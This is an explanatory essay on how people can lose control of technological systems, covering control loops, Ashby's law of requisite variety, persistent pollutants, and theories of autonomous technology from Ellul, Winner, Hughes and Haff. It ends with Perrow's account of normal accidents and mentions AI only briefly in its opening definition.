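# Technological systems that people build and no one controls: side effects, waste, weapons and the comparison with AI

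## What it means to lose control of something people built

The idea that technology can escape its makers' control is about two hundred years old. Thomas Carlyle and Ralph Waldo Emerson worried about it in the nineteenth century, and physicists, economists and biologists took it up in the twentieth. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner used the title phrase to group these complaints and any other claim that technology is out of human control. The usual examples are waste that stays dangerous for longer than the institutions that made it last, weapons stockpiles that are hard to use, keep or destroy, and the agencies that manage both. More recently, people have applied the idea to AI, where "loss of control" generally means that people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop AI systems or the changes those systems cause.

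Winner points out that the phrase "out of control" is interesting only where people had expected to be in control. Nobody says we have lost control of volcanoes, for example, because we never controlled them. So it helps to settle what people expected to control and what controlling it would involve.

The technology that people expected to control is seldom just a machine. Winner distinguishes four things that the word "technology" can mean. Apparatus is the physical equipment, such as a railway's locomotives and signals. Technique is the skills, methods and routines of the people who use it, such as the signalling rules. Organisation is the factories, bureaucracies, armies and research teams that arrange the work, and on a railway it is the company. A network joins people and apparatus over long distances, as a railway's lines, stations and staff do together. A technological system is the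 machines plus the people, procedures and organisations needed to run them. A driver can switch off a locomotive in seconds, but a railway has no such switch, and a good deal of confusion about control comes from failing to distinguish the machine from the system.

### Control as a loop

Control is the ability to notice what a system is doing, compare it with what people want, and change, stop or reverse it in time. Engineers draw this as a loop. A controller, which may be a person, a committee or an electronic device, measures the system, compares the measurement with a goal, works out and applies a correction, then measures again. *Overview of the Field*, a chapter from a 2002 expert report on control engineering, treats this loop as the discipline's central concept.

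In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2012) lists four things a controller must have: a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and a model of it. A railway signalman's goal is to avoid collisions. He acts through signals and points, observes through the window and the instruments, and keeps a mental model of where the trains are. If fog blocks his view or a lever jams, he will know. A wrong model is worse because he may not notice that anything is wrong. For example, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing that the doors to the car deck were shut, when they were open.

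*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how operators at a chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, lost control of a reactor in much this way in 2014. They were restarting it after maintenance by warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. That had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene reacted, and gas built up. An automatic device closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which also trapped the gas. The operators, who had no training in start-up and no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. The reactor exploded, even though every protective device had worked as designed up to that point.

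The words "in time" matter in the definition because control is subject to delays. The equipment may be slow to obey a command, the process may be slow to respond, and the sensors may report only at intervals. If a room warms by a tenth of a degree a minute and the thermometer runs ten minutes behind, a thermostat that turns off the heat only when the reading reaches the target will overshoot by a full degree, so a good one cuts the heat early. Because a command that would have been right ten minutes ago can be harmful now, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list a safe command given too early or too late as a distinct type of unsafe action, alongside giving the wrong command and failing to give a needed one.

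Delay matters most where a controller can respond only to errors that have already happened. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), worked this out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A mouse that sees a cat coming can act before it is harmed, but when someone puts a cold flask in a water bath, the thermostat reacts only once the water has begun to cool. Such a controller can never be perfect, because its only information is the error it exists to remove. It can still be very useful if small errors come first and are survivable, as when an animal gets thirsty long before it would die of thirst. Where the first noticeable error is already a disaster or cannot be undone, reacting to errors provides no control.

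### Why a controller needs enough responses

A controller can see clearly and act promptly but still have too few possible responses. Ashby used a game to prove the law of requisite variety, which describes this limit. One player, who stands for the world, picks a row in a table of letters, which is the disturbance. The controller sees the row and picks a column, which is the response. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome. No letter appears twice in the same column, so a controller who gives the same response to two different disturbances gets two different outcomes.

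Suppose the table has 12 rows for disturbances and 4 columns for responses. Each letter appears at most once per column, so it can be the outcome for at most 4 of the 12 rows. The controller therefore can't reduce the 12 disturbances to fewer than 3 outcomes, and some tables will leave more. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. (In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction: 3.58 bits of disturbance minus 2 bits of response leaves 1.58 bits, or 3 outcomes.) To get the same outcome every time, this controller would need 12 responses.

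This limit is a mathematical fact about tables, so a cleverer machine can't get around it. But the restriction on the columns often doesn't hold in real life, and then fewer responses are enough. A tortoise's shell, for example, makes many different bites and blows equally harmless. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference entry on Ashby's result, calls this effect buffering. If buffering made each outcome appear three times in every column, 4 responses could be enough for all 12 disturbances.

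A safe way to stop also reduces the number of separate plans people need. Old railway semaphores carried weights, so that if the cable broke, the arm dropped to "stop". The signalman did not need a separate plan for each way a cable could break. This works because a stationary train is usually safe. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so its crew need many more responses ready.

Ashby's law alone cannot show that a large system is beyond control, because someone must also establish how many disturbances need different responses. In *Technosphere*, the geologist Peter Haff (2023) cites Ashby to support the view that the worldwide network of people and technology is largely beyond human control, but he does not estimate how many disturbances need different responses.

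### Four failures that go by one name

People who say that a technology is out of control may mean that it had effects no one foresaw, that it has effects no one can remove, that no one can stop it without unacceptable losses, or that no one is in charge of the whole system, even though someone is in charge of each part. A single case can involve some or all of these problems, and they have different remedies.

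The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of unforeseen effects in his 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He named five causes. The first is ignorance, which is sometimes reasonable because finding out more would take more time than anyone has. The second is error, typically the assumption that what worked before will work again. The third, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting the immediate result so badly that one does not look past it. The fourth is feeling that one's basic values require an action whatever follows from it. The fifth is that a public prediction can defeat itself, because people hear it and change what they do.

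Moerdijk is a clear example of error in Merton's sense, because the catalyst had been safe and people assumed it still was. When the cause is urgent interest or binding values, the knowledge may have been available, but nobody sought it. Merton also warned against equating "unforeseen" with "bad". Some unforeseen effects are welcome, and many harmful side effects are ones that everybody expected.

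### A stock that outlasts its source

Effects that no one can remove are easiest to understand with arithmetic. Suppose a factory releases a long-lasting chemical. Write S for the stock, the tonnes that have built up in the environment; r for the flow, the tonnes released each year; and k for the fraction of the stock that breaks down each year. Then

dS/dt = r − kS

The stock grows by the amount released each year, r, and shrinks in proportion to its own size, at a rate k. If it starts at zero, its size after t years is S(t) = (r/k)(1 − e^(−kt)). With a release of 100 tonnes a year and a removal rate of 1% a year, the stock after 50 years is 10,000 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or about 3,935 tonnes, and is losing about 39 tonnes a year.

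| Choice in year 50 | Release (tonnes a year) | Removal (tonnes a year) | Change in stock (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 39 | +61 |
| Halve the release | 50 | 39 | +11 |
| Stop completely | 0 | 39 | −39 |

Halving the release would be a major political achievement in most places, but the stock would still grow, towards a new ceiling of 5,000 tonnes. Holding it level would take a cut of about 61%. If the release stopped completely, half the stock would remain after 69 years (ln 2 divided by 0.01) and a tenth after 230.

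Delay makes this worse. Suppose harm begins at 3,000 tonnes, a level the stock reaches shortly before year 36. If people then need ten years to detect the harm, agree on its cause and end all releases, the stock will climb to about 3,670 tonnes. It will take another 20 years to fall back to 3,000, so the harm will last about 30 years in total.

For a given rate of release, k determines how much of a chemical builds up and how quickly it declines after a ban. Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, compare hypothetical chemicals with half-lives of 2 days and 2,000 days. In the equation above, a steady release of 100 tonnes a year levels off at less than one tonne for the short-lived chemical and at about 790 tonnes for the long-lived one. If the short-lived chemical were banned, it would be nearly gone within weeks. People can in principle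 raise k by cleaning up, but Cousins and colleagues regard that as feasible only at contamination hotspots, not across the world's oceans. The equation may also understate how much of a chemical remains, because part of what it counts as removal may be the chemical sinking into deep water or deep soil, where it is out of the way but still exists.

An unforeseen effect does far more damage when it comes from a persistent material that has built up, because the material is already widespread by the time anyone discovers the effect. Cousins and colleagues quote a warning from 1977 that the build-up of persistent materials "could become entirely out of control".

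### Who could stop it, and at what price

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, show that people can stop releasing a substance even when they failed to foresee its harm and cannot quickly undo it. In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock concluded that CFCs in the air posed "no conceivable hazard", but within a few years researchers had found that they destroy the ozone layer. Cousins and colleagues estimate that the layer will take decades to recover. Governments agreed to cut some CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later to phase them out by 2000. It helped that industry found substitutes quickly, although many of those turned out to be strong greenhouse gases.

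The worst effects of other systems would end soon after a shutdown, but too much depends on these systems for anyone to shut them down. David Collingridge described how this happens in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much part of the economic and social fabric "that its control is extremely difficult" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the later difficulty to groups with an interest in keeping the technology going.

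People can also miss flaws in a system because changing it is expensive. Leveson argues that once a complex design is finished, fixing a deep flaw costs so much that safety reviews drift towards showing that the design is safe. The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found that the reviewers had set out to show that the aircraft was safe rather than to look for what was unsafe.

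We also need to say who finds a system bearable. If a plant keeps running because its owners profit from it, while the neighbours object, the owners control it, and the neighbours' complaint is about power rather than a loss of control.

In the remaining case, no one controls the system as a whole. If every aircraft takes its own best route, too many arrive at a popular hub at once, even though each crew flies well. Leveson uses this example to show that controlling the parts well does not ensure good control of the whole, and suggests that the financial crisis that began in 2007 was similar. Air traffic control solves the aircraft problem by adding a controller who manages the flow of traffic as a whole, so this kind of failure can be temporary. A system can also work without a central controller, as the English language does. The lack of one becomes a problem when the system produces something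 people do not want and no one can change it.

Having someone nominally in charge may not help much. Ashby applied the law of requisite variety to Hitler's supposedly total control over Germany and concluded that it amounted to one man's power to regulate, though he said only future tests could tell whether this was true. The conclusion leaves out much of what a dictator can do through subordinates who share his goal.

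### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that an effect was unforeseen is a document from before the harm in which competent people considered the question and got it wrong. Lovelock's 1973 verdict is one example. Accounts written afterwards are much weaker evidence, since everyone involved has a reason to say that nobody could have known. An early warning that someone filed and forgot counts against the claim that the effect was unforeseen. The evidence from Moerdijk is mixed. The operators were unaware of the danger, but the altered catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants.

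Observers can tell whether an effect is removable only after its source stops. High concentrations during continuing release are weak evidence that it can't be removed, because even a short-lived chemical is plentiful while factories keep emitting it. Stronger evidence is a stock that barely falls for years after a verified stop. A rapid decline would refute the claim that the effect can't be removed, as would a clean-up that works at full scale and that someone has actually paid for.

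Claims that a system cannot be stopped are the hardest to test because people so rarely try to stop one. A system may still be running only because its owners want it to, so its continued operation doesn't show that it can't be stopped. Predictions that a shutdown would be disastrous deserve suspicion when they come from people who would lose by it. Stronger evidence that a system can't be stopped is a serious attempt that people abandoned because of losses or harm they could document. A completed phase-out, as with CFCs, is good evidence that a system can be stopped.

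To show that no one controls a system, one has to look for a controller. Leveson says any manager in a control loop needs responsibility for the result, authority to act on it, and accountability, which depends partly on feedback. No one controls the system if no person or body has all three for the system as a whole, and harm arises while each part is meeting its own goals. This can hold even where a regulator has a statute and an office. The Dutch inspectors at Moerdijk had both, but on their annual visits they only checked that the company had the right documents and made a few spot checks on whether anyone was following them.

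## Theories that large technical systems govern themselves

Some writers have argued that large technical systems set their own direction, whoever is nominally in charge. In their view, repairs such as telling inspectors to check the reactor as well as the paperwork become less effective as systems grow, or do not work at all. The best-known versions of this argument come from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, Winner, the American historian Thomas Hughes and Haff. Their claims differ greatly in strength. Hughes held only that big, old systems are hard to redirect, while Haff holds that the worldwide system is largely beyond control.

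### Ellul's self-directing technique

Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1954 in French, 1964 in English) is about *la technique*, his term for all the methods people have worked out rationally to get the most efficient result. It covers assembly lines, but also advertising, accounting and exam coaching.

Ellul argued that technique produces more technique without anyone deciding it should. Winner finds three premises behind this argument. The first is that people everywhere are willing to look for technical improvements and use them. The second is that every technical field has people organised to work on improvements. The third is that there is already a stock of techniques to combine, as when the internal combustion engine made the car and the submarine possible. If all three hold, new techniques will keep arriving, and faster as the stock grows, as Ellul expected. Ten techniques make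 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so the number of useful combinations can grow quickly even if most pairs are useless.

The best evidence for this is that several people often invent the same thing at once. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber collected cases, including the telegraph, photography and the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both invented in 1876. The physicist Werner Heisenberg reasoned the same way in 1945, when he and other captive German scientists heard about Hiroshima. He thought that if Otto Hahn, one of the prisoners, hadn't discovered nuclear fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later.

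This shows that an individual inventor is replaceable, but not that a society has to use what inventors find. Hero of Alexandria built a simple steam engine in antiquity, and it remained a toy. Winner faults Ellul for failing to separate invention from adoption. The criticism matters because Ellul's first premise, that people are willing to adopt whatever works, is true of only some societies. Even modern scientists sometimes hold back. In 1974 and 1975 molecular biologists suspended some of their DNA research because they feared it was dangerous. They soon resumed, having decided that the safeguards were adequate.

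Ellul answered the objection that people still choose among techniques by saying that they simply pick the most efficient one, which a machine could do just as well. But someone has to decide what to be efficient at, and historians and sociologists have found that people's interests influence that decision. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described two ways of automating machine tools after the Second World War. In one, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the movements for the machine to repeat. In the other, called numerical control, engineers in an office wrote the instructions from a drawing. Noble argued that managers favoured numerical control partly because it took decisions away from the shop floor. The US Air Force's role complicates this example, since it paid for much of the work and wanted curved aircraft parts that were very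 hard to make by hand. But even then, a customer had decided what the machines should be efficient at.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made a similar point about nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). Missile guidance improved so steadily that its progress looked inevitable. But airlines used related equipment, and once it was accurate enough for them, they mostly asked for reliability and lower costs instead of more accuracy.

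### Drift, and ends that follow the means

Winner's own theory applies even to a machine as small as a snowmobile. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland, began using snowmobiles instead of skis and dog sleds because the machines let them do the annual roundup in a single operation. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto recorded that herders no longer spent the winter close to their animals, so tame reindeer went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines and had to sell their reindeer, and a fairly equal society soon became unequal.

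Winner calls it drift when a series of deliberate choices leads to a result nobody chose. People adopt a technology for a narrow purpose, and its effects combine with those of other technologies in ways nobody has studied. The people who will lose by it usually organise too late, for the reasons Collingridge gave.

He adds that unintended consequences are "not *not* intended". A plan for a new technology seldom includes anything to prevent side effects, because people half expect that some of them will be welcome. They want benefits they can't yet name and accept the harms in exchange. He also points out that many harms were easy to foresee. Nobody needed advanced science to predict that cities would get noisier. But this weakens the case for autonomy, since a society that drifts because it doesn't look ahead could start doing so, for example by requiring tests before sale.

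Winner's second idea, reverse adaptation, is that people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. He gives the example of American college entrance exams, which used multiple-choice questions because computers marked them. Teachers concentrated on what the exams measured, and by the 1970s people worried that pupils' writing was getting worse.

He thinks the same happens to whole organisations. A large system depends on suppliers, customers and regulators. Surprises from any of them are expensive, because the system's parts interlock and its investments take years to pay off. So managers buy up suppliers, sign long contracts, lobby and advertise. The system's intended purpose could also change unexpectedly, so they try to shape that too, until society asks for what the system can already supply.

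Winner writes that NASA needed a new purpose after it landed people on the Moon. It proposed a space shuttle, trips to the planets and colonies on asteroids, and the underlying argument for each was that the country must not let the team break up. Winner hypothesizes that a system that seems important enough to society will get support for its new purpose, whatever the merits of that purpose.

The record fits only part of this. Organisations do look for reasons to continue, but they don't always get their way. NASA did go looking for missions, but its share of the federal budget fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. Winner also cites the SST, a planned American supersonic airliner, but Congress had stopped paying for it in 1971, six years before his book came out.

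### Captives of other people

Winner writes that systems "decide" and "seek", but in his examples only managers and lobbyists do so. The industrial engineer Seymour Melman had already objected to this way of talking in *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), a study of who ran American military industry. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote. He thought that talk of people in the grip of their weapons was self-defeating, because it made change seem impossible and drew attention away from the officials who made the decisions. More recently, Pieper (2024) asks in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?* whether modern technology is a strategy of humanity towards nature or of some humans over others.

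Winner quotes Melman and largely agrees with him. Winner admits that his own approach is one-sided, but argues that it raises questions that ordinary political analysis misses.

One way to decide between them is to see what happens when the people at the top change. If new leaders with different aims soon behave like the old ones, the structure explains much of their behaviour. If the system changes course, Melman is right. The end of the SST supports him, because the people who controlled the money withdrew it. But his rule doesn't cover every case. It is hard to say whose captive a Sámi family was when it had to sell its reindeer. Its neighbours bought snowmobiles to make herding easier, and no one could have released the family by changing his mind.

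### An excuse for everyone

Winner argues that as systems grow more complex, the people inside them understand less of the whole and can lose the ability to direct it, even from the top. He cites the American bombing of North Vietnam, which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advised the Pentagon, reviewed in 1966. The bombing was meant to cut supplies to the South and break the North's will to fight. The reviewers found no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war. Intelligence staff had counted the bridges, roads and railway tracks destroyed, but nobody had systematically connected those counts with the aims of the campaign, so the control loop lacked a comparison with the goal.

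But the reviewers noticed this and said so bluntly. Their report shows that an organisation can find out that it is failing. They then recommended a barrier of sensors and weapons, which they expected to need repeated improvement as the enemy overcame it.

Complexity also makes it hard to say who is to blame. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, said at his trial in 1961 that he was a small cog. Lawyers for William Calley, the American lieutenant tried for the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, argued that he was a minor part of a vast machine, while his superiors said they had not known what was happening in the field. Winner observes that both closeness to the deed and distance from it had become excuses. He expected the same difficulty with computer programs that their programmers do not fully understand.

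The German sociologist Ulrich Beck reached a similar conclusion by looking at pollution, and called the problem organised irresponsibility. Laws usually require a victim to prove that a particular company caused a particular harm. This gets harder to prove as the number of polluting companies grows, so widespread pollution protects each polluter. Beck's example was a lead-crystal factory in Bavaria whose dust visibly damaged the town around it. Three other glassworks nearby gave off the same pollutants, which helped the factory in court.

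Beck goes further than Winner by tracing the excuse to rules of proof, which people can change. In 1972 a Japanese court held six companies in Yokkaichi jointly liable for residents' asthma. It relied on statistics about disease in the area and did not require the victims to show which company's smoke had made each person ill. Courts can also reject the excuse of having been only a small cog, as they did when they convicted Eichmann and Calley.

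### The Kaiser and the railway timetable

One of Winner's examples of a ruler who could not stop his own system comes from Barbara Tuchman's history *The Guns of August* (1962). On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany ordered general mobilisation. This started the Schlieffen plan, under which most of the army would attack France quickly before turning on Russia. The army had to call up and move two million men. One of its forty corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many again for its supplies. The timetable specified how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time.

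Later that day the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might keep France neutral. The Kaiser saw a chance to avoid fighting on two fronts. He called in the chief of the General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, and told him to stop the advance in the west and send the army east. Moltke replied that it could not be done. The arrangements had taken a year, he said, and changing them would produce a disorganised mob without supplies.

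Winner treats this as a case of a system that was unstoppable "even by his imperial command". But he also reports evidence, taken from Tuchman, that someone could have halted the plan. It comes from General Hermann von Staab, the head of the railway division, who heard about the exchange only after the war and took it as an insult to his department. According to the military historian Tsouras (2013), Staab published a book in 1925 to show that he could have moved a million men, in four armies, to the east in ten days.

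Staab isn't an ideal witness, because he was defending his department eleven years later and his plan for the trains existed only on paper. Getting a million men to the Russian border is also easier than getting them there ready to fight. But Moltke was no more neutral, since he was defending his own plan. Nobody tested either man's claim, because the ambassador had wishfully misread the offer from London and, as the history site Weapons and Warfare recounts, the Kaiser then told Moltke to go ahead.

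Two other facts count against the idea that the machinery had simply taken over. Tuchman records that the Kaiser had an order sent telling the division about to enter Luxembourg to stop, and some soldiers who had already crossed the border soon heard that there had been a mistake. The General Staff had also kept an up-to-date plan for sending the main force east until 1913, when Moltke, the chief of staff, let it lapse. Germany had only one response ready in August 1914 largely because he had decided it didn't need another.

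The Kaiser could give orders, but he relied on Moltke alone to tell him which orders were possible, and he did not ask the man who ran the trains. Winner thinks it was no comfort to the Kaiser that the plan could in fact have been halted. That is fair, because for someone who has minutes to decide, believing that he can't stop a system has much the same effect as being unable to. But the remedies are different. A leader who is wrongly told that something can't be done needs a second opinion and a spare plan, and the Kaiser could have had both.

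The case also does little to explain why the war began. A history of the Battle of the Marne that appears on Magistoria's *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) rejects the idea that a "military doomsday machine" drove Europe's leaders to war.

### Hughes and technological momentum

Hughes, who studied how systems such as electric power networks grow, made a more modest claim. As a system gets bigger, it acquires equipment that lasts for decades, specialized workers, suppliers, laws and customers. Many people come to depend on it and have reason to keep it going, so changing its direction becomes harder each year. He called this technological momentum, and concluded that society mostly shapes a system while it is young, but that a mature system shapes society more than society shapes it.

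Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 article about the German chemical industry. Shortly before the First World War, the company BASF had learned to make ammonia by combining hydrogen and nitrogen under high pressure. This left it with large plants and engineers with rare skills, which it used in the 1920s to make methanol and then to make petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with imported oil. In 1933 IG Farben, the larger company that BASF had joined, signed a contract with Hitler's government that guaranteed a price for the petrol. Hughes argued that IG Farben's commitment to the technology had helped push it towards the Nazis.

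Melman's objection is much weaker against Hughes's account, because Hughes attributed the motive to the managers and engineers who had built their careers on the plants. He also did not say that momentum is irresistible. It is a matter of degree, and it should be visible in the time and expense of changing a system.

Germany's departure from nuclear power is a good test of these theories. The government and the power companies first agreed on it in 2000. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. A rich country thus deliberately shut down a mature technical system, which is hard to reconcile with Ellul's theory. The process took 23 years and several changes of policy, roughly as Hughes's theory would predict.

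### Haff's six rules

Haff, who trained as a physicist, applies the idea of autonomy to the whole planet. His technosphere includes nearly all the world's people and their machines, farms, companies and governments, and he treats it as a physical system like the atmosphere. *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014) sums up its behaviour in six rules. The examples in the last column are only illustrations.

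| Rule | What it states | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessibility | Large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of their human parts | A tax authority reaches a taxpayer only through a letter, a website or an official |
| Impotence | Most humans cannot significantly influence large technological systems | One household that turns off its lights makes no difference to the power grid |
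| Control | A human cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than he has | One dispatcher cannot direct every vehicle in a city |
| Reciprocity | A human can interact directly only with systems his own size | A passenger deals with a clerk and never with the airline as a whole |
| Performance | Most humans must do at least some work that supports the technosphere | People go to work and pay their electricity bills |
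| Provision | The technosphere must provide an environment in which most humans can survive and function | Cities have water, food and hospitals |

The rule of control is Ashby's law of requisite variety, applied to one person. In his 2023 entry on the technosphere, Haff uses it to argue that the technosphere is largely beyond human control. The technosphere grew piecemeal, with no overall design, and has run for years on a global scale although nobody understands how the whole works. He reasons that it therefore probably has more ways of behaving than any would-be controller knows about or can regulate. In a published conversation with Hörl, Haff grants that people have authority locally, but says that at a large scale a person is like a molecule carried along by a wave.

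The 2023 entry also includes a rule of agency, under which every system has the purpose of ensuring its own survival. Haff says this implies neither consciousness nor intention. A contributor to Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* defends the idea with the example of a power cut. When part of the grid fails, many people and automatic devices get it working again at once, "as if it were autonomous". But the repair crews come because people want electricity and pay for it. They would also take the line down if its owners told them to, so the example fits human control just as well.

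### Collective control and Haff's reply

*The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (2017), by the Earth system scientists Donges, Lucht and colleagues, is the fullest reply to Haff. They accept that technology constrains people. For example, investors in fossil fuels want their money back, which slows the move to renewable energy. But they object that Haff compares single individuals with worldwide systems and leaves out the governments, companies and social movements in between. Individuals influence these groups, and the groups can influence technology on a large scale. Donges and colleagues call the groups' influence on technology macro-agency, and give the ban on CFCs and Germany's nuclear exit as examples.

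Like Merton, they point out that people react to what they hear about their own society, and that a prediction can fulfil itself as well as defeat itself. People differ in this from water molecules, which don't react to theories about waves. If enough people believed that no one could control the technosphere, they might stop trying, which would help make the theory true.

Donges and colleagues propose replacing Haff's picture with adaptive networks, computer models in which nodes stand for people, institutions, machines and parts of the environment, and links stand for how they depend on each other. The nodes and links change each other, so technology and society evolve together and neither simply drives the other. Decision rules represent human choice at several levels, from the individual to the state. A researcher could then run the model to test whether those choices make any difference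 to the whole. The paper describes a research programme and contains no such model. Donges and colleagues acknowledge that building one would take an enormous amount of data and some drastic simplifications.

Their argument is weaker where they say that Haff's view is incompatible with the usual thinking about sustainable development, which assumes that people can steer technology towards goals they have chosen. That incompatibility, if it exists, doesn't make his view false. Haff answered this point in 2023 by arguing that physical necessity sets the limits within which anyone can pursue such goals, so a detached look at that necessity has to come first. He does not discuss CFCs or the German reactors, which are the better objection.

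He could reasonably say that both examples concern only parts of the technosphere. People still have refrigerators and electricity, and the technosphere as a whole kept growing. That is true, but it makes the claim of autonomy much less alarming, because if people can remove the parts that do the most harm, it may not matter much that they can't direct the rest.

In *Fighting the Technosphere, and other Anthropocenic Angsts (A Kitchen Debate)*, Hecht and Edwards (2016), who study the politics of technology, raise the related worry that the concept of the technosphere treats politics as a game of whack-a-mole that can never restrain the system. One found the concept inspiring and the other found it regressive. Both thought their field was poorly equipped for questions on this scale, and both were intrigued by the idea of treating technical systems as metabolisms.

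Haff's practical advice also seems to conflict with his theory. He thinks humanity faces a dilemma because better health care and protection from disasters need ever more energy, yet no system can increase its energy use indefinitely. As a short-term compromise, he suggests that people support growth in energy use while directing the energy into fields such as medicine or removing carbon from the air. But people who could direct the world's energy in this way would have a good deal of control over the technosphere. Haff distinguishes between controlling the technosphere and getting a response from it, but there is little difference between the two if the response includes sending energy where people want it to go.

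### From "no individual" to "no one"

The argument that no one can control a large system because no individual controls the whole fails for several reasons. The simplest is that the rules about who cannot influence large systems are worded to cover only "most humans", which leaves room for a few who can, such as the head of a central bank or the owner of a large company.

Groups also have more possible responses than their members. If ten officials can each take four actions, they have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, so in Ashby's terms the group's capacity is 20 bits and each member's is 2. This is an upper limit, because the officials have to share information and act together, and many of the combinations will have the same effect. A badly organised group may do worse than one competent person. But organisation varies from case to case, so no general law about individuals can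 settle how well a group will do.

The argument also assumes that controlling a system means controlling everything it does. A room of 50 cubic metres contains roughly 10²⁷ molecules of air. A thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off cannot direct them individually, yet it keeps the temperature within a degree or so, which is all it needs to do. Similarly, people who want to limit the harm from a technology often need to keep only a few quantities within bounds.

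People may still fail. The amount of carbon dioxide in the air is a single number that scientists have measured continuously since 1958, and it is still going up even though governments have many ways to reduce emissions. The trouble is that these measures are costly and governments have not agreed on who should pay, so the obstacle is again the interests that Melman and Hughes wrote about.

### Whether evidence could count against the theories

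Ellul's theory is very hard to refute. He allowed that any particular technique might run into a barrier and claimed unlimited progress only for the whole ensemble, so an abandoned technology is not evidence against him. He also said that things would go as he described only if people did not pull themselves together, so the theory would survive even if they did. Winner argues that theories in which technology evolves by itself are circular. They are built on categories that leave out conscious human choice, so their conclusion that choice hardly matters is already assumed. He suspects Ellul of the same circularity but doesn't think it is enough to dismiss him, because the three premises about invention are factual claims that can be checked.

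Winner's ideas are easier to test when he makes them specific. He claims, for example, that organisations look for new missions when the old ones run out. A historian could test this by listing organisations that finished their work and counting how many simply closed. His idea of drift is harder to test, because almost any technology has some effect that nobody chose. It would be more useful to know how often people noticed and corrected such effects, but Winner offers cases that he picked because they were vivid.

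Hughes's theory makes the clearest prediction: the same change should be harder to make in an old, large system than in a young, small one. This theory, too, risks being circular if the only evidence of momentum is that a system didn't change. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the invested capital, jobs and contracts beforehand and then checking whether they predict how long a change takes.

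Haff says that every system has, by definition, the purpose of surviving, so no evidence could count against that claim. His claim about energy can be tested. He argues that where energy is abundant, a system has more ways to increase its use than to hold it level, so we should expect growth. A long decline in world energy use, without a collapse in living standards, would count against him. So far the total has fallen only briefly, as in 2009 and 2020, and then recovered. But we would see the same pattern if billions of people simply wanted warmer homes and more travel, so we can't tell from the figures whether any system controls people.

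### Unplugging things to see what happens

Winner suggested that technologies should be understandable to non-experts, easy to alter and unlikely to make people dependent on them, and that the people who have to live with a technology should help plan it. But he doubted that anyone knew how to apply these remedies in a world already full of technological systems.

Winner proposed a method of studying technologies that he called epistemological Luddism. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines during the industrial revolution. By Winner's account, they sensibly asked whether a new machine improved the product and whether it improved the work. He wanted people to agree to disconnect a technology for a while and study what happened, without breaking anything or endangering anyone. A group might give up cars, television or the telephone, write down what they missed,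 and then decide whether to go back and on what terms. An institution might disconnect a link in its own organisation to learn what the link was for. He also suggested that society could sometimes let a failing system collapse instead of paying to keep it running.

The proposal has limits. No one can shut down a hospital or a city's water supply as an experiment, and a few volunteers who give up their telephones learn little about how a whole country would manage without them. People might also stop missing after ten years what they missed in the first month. But the method aims to fill an important gap in the evidence, since there have been few real attempts to stop a large system.

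Stockholm tried something similar in 2006, although it charged drivers rather than disconnecting anything. For seven months, drivers paid to enter or leave the inner city on weekdays. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and most of the lost traffic returned when the trial ended. Most residents had opposed the charge before the trial, but a narrow majority in the city voted to keep it in the referendum that followed.

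## Are accidents built into complex systems? Field studies and statistics

Stockholm could experiment with its charge because a mistake would have been easy to undo. Trial and error is much riskier in a nuclear reactor or a chemical works, where the first serious mistake may be a disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some of these systems are bound to have accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is arranged, though they may be very rare.

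### Complexity and coupling

Perrow starts from the fact that nothing people build is perfect. The design, equipment, procedures, supplies and operators can all go wrong. Engineers add alarms and backups, which deal with most single failures. But sometimes two or more small failures happen together and interact in a way that no designer foresaw and no training covered.

This is most likely in systems with what Perrow calls interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that are hard to see. The parts may sit close together or depend on the same power supply, and operators may have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another saves fuel, but a fault in the first process can disrupt the second. An assembly line is linear by comparison. Each step affects the next, and people can usually see where a fault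 began.

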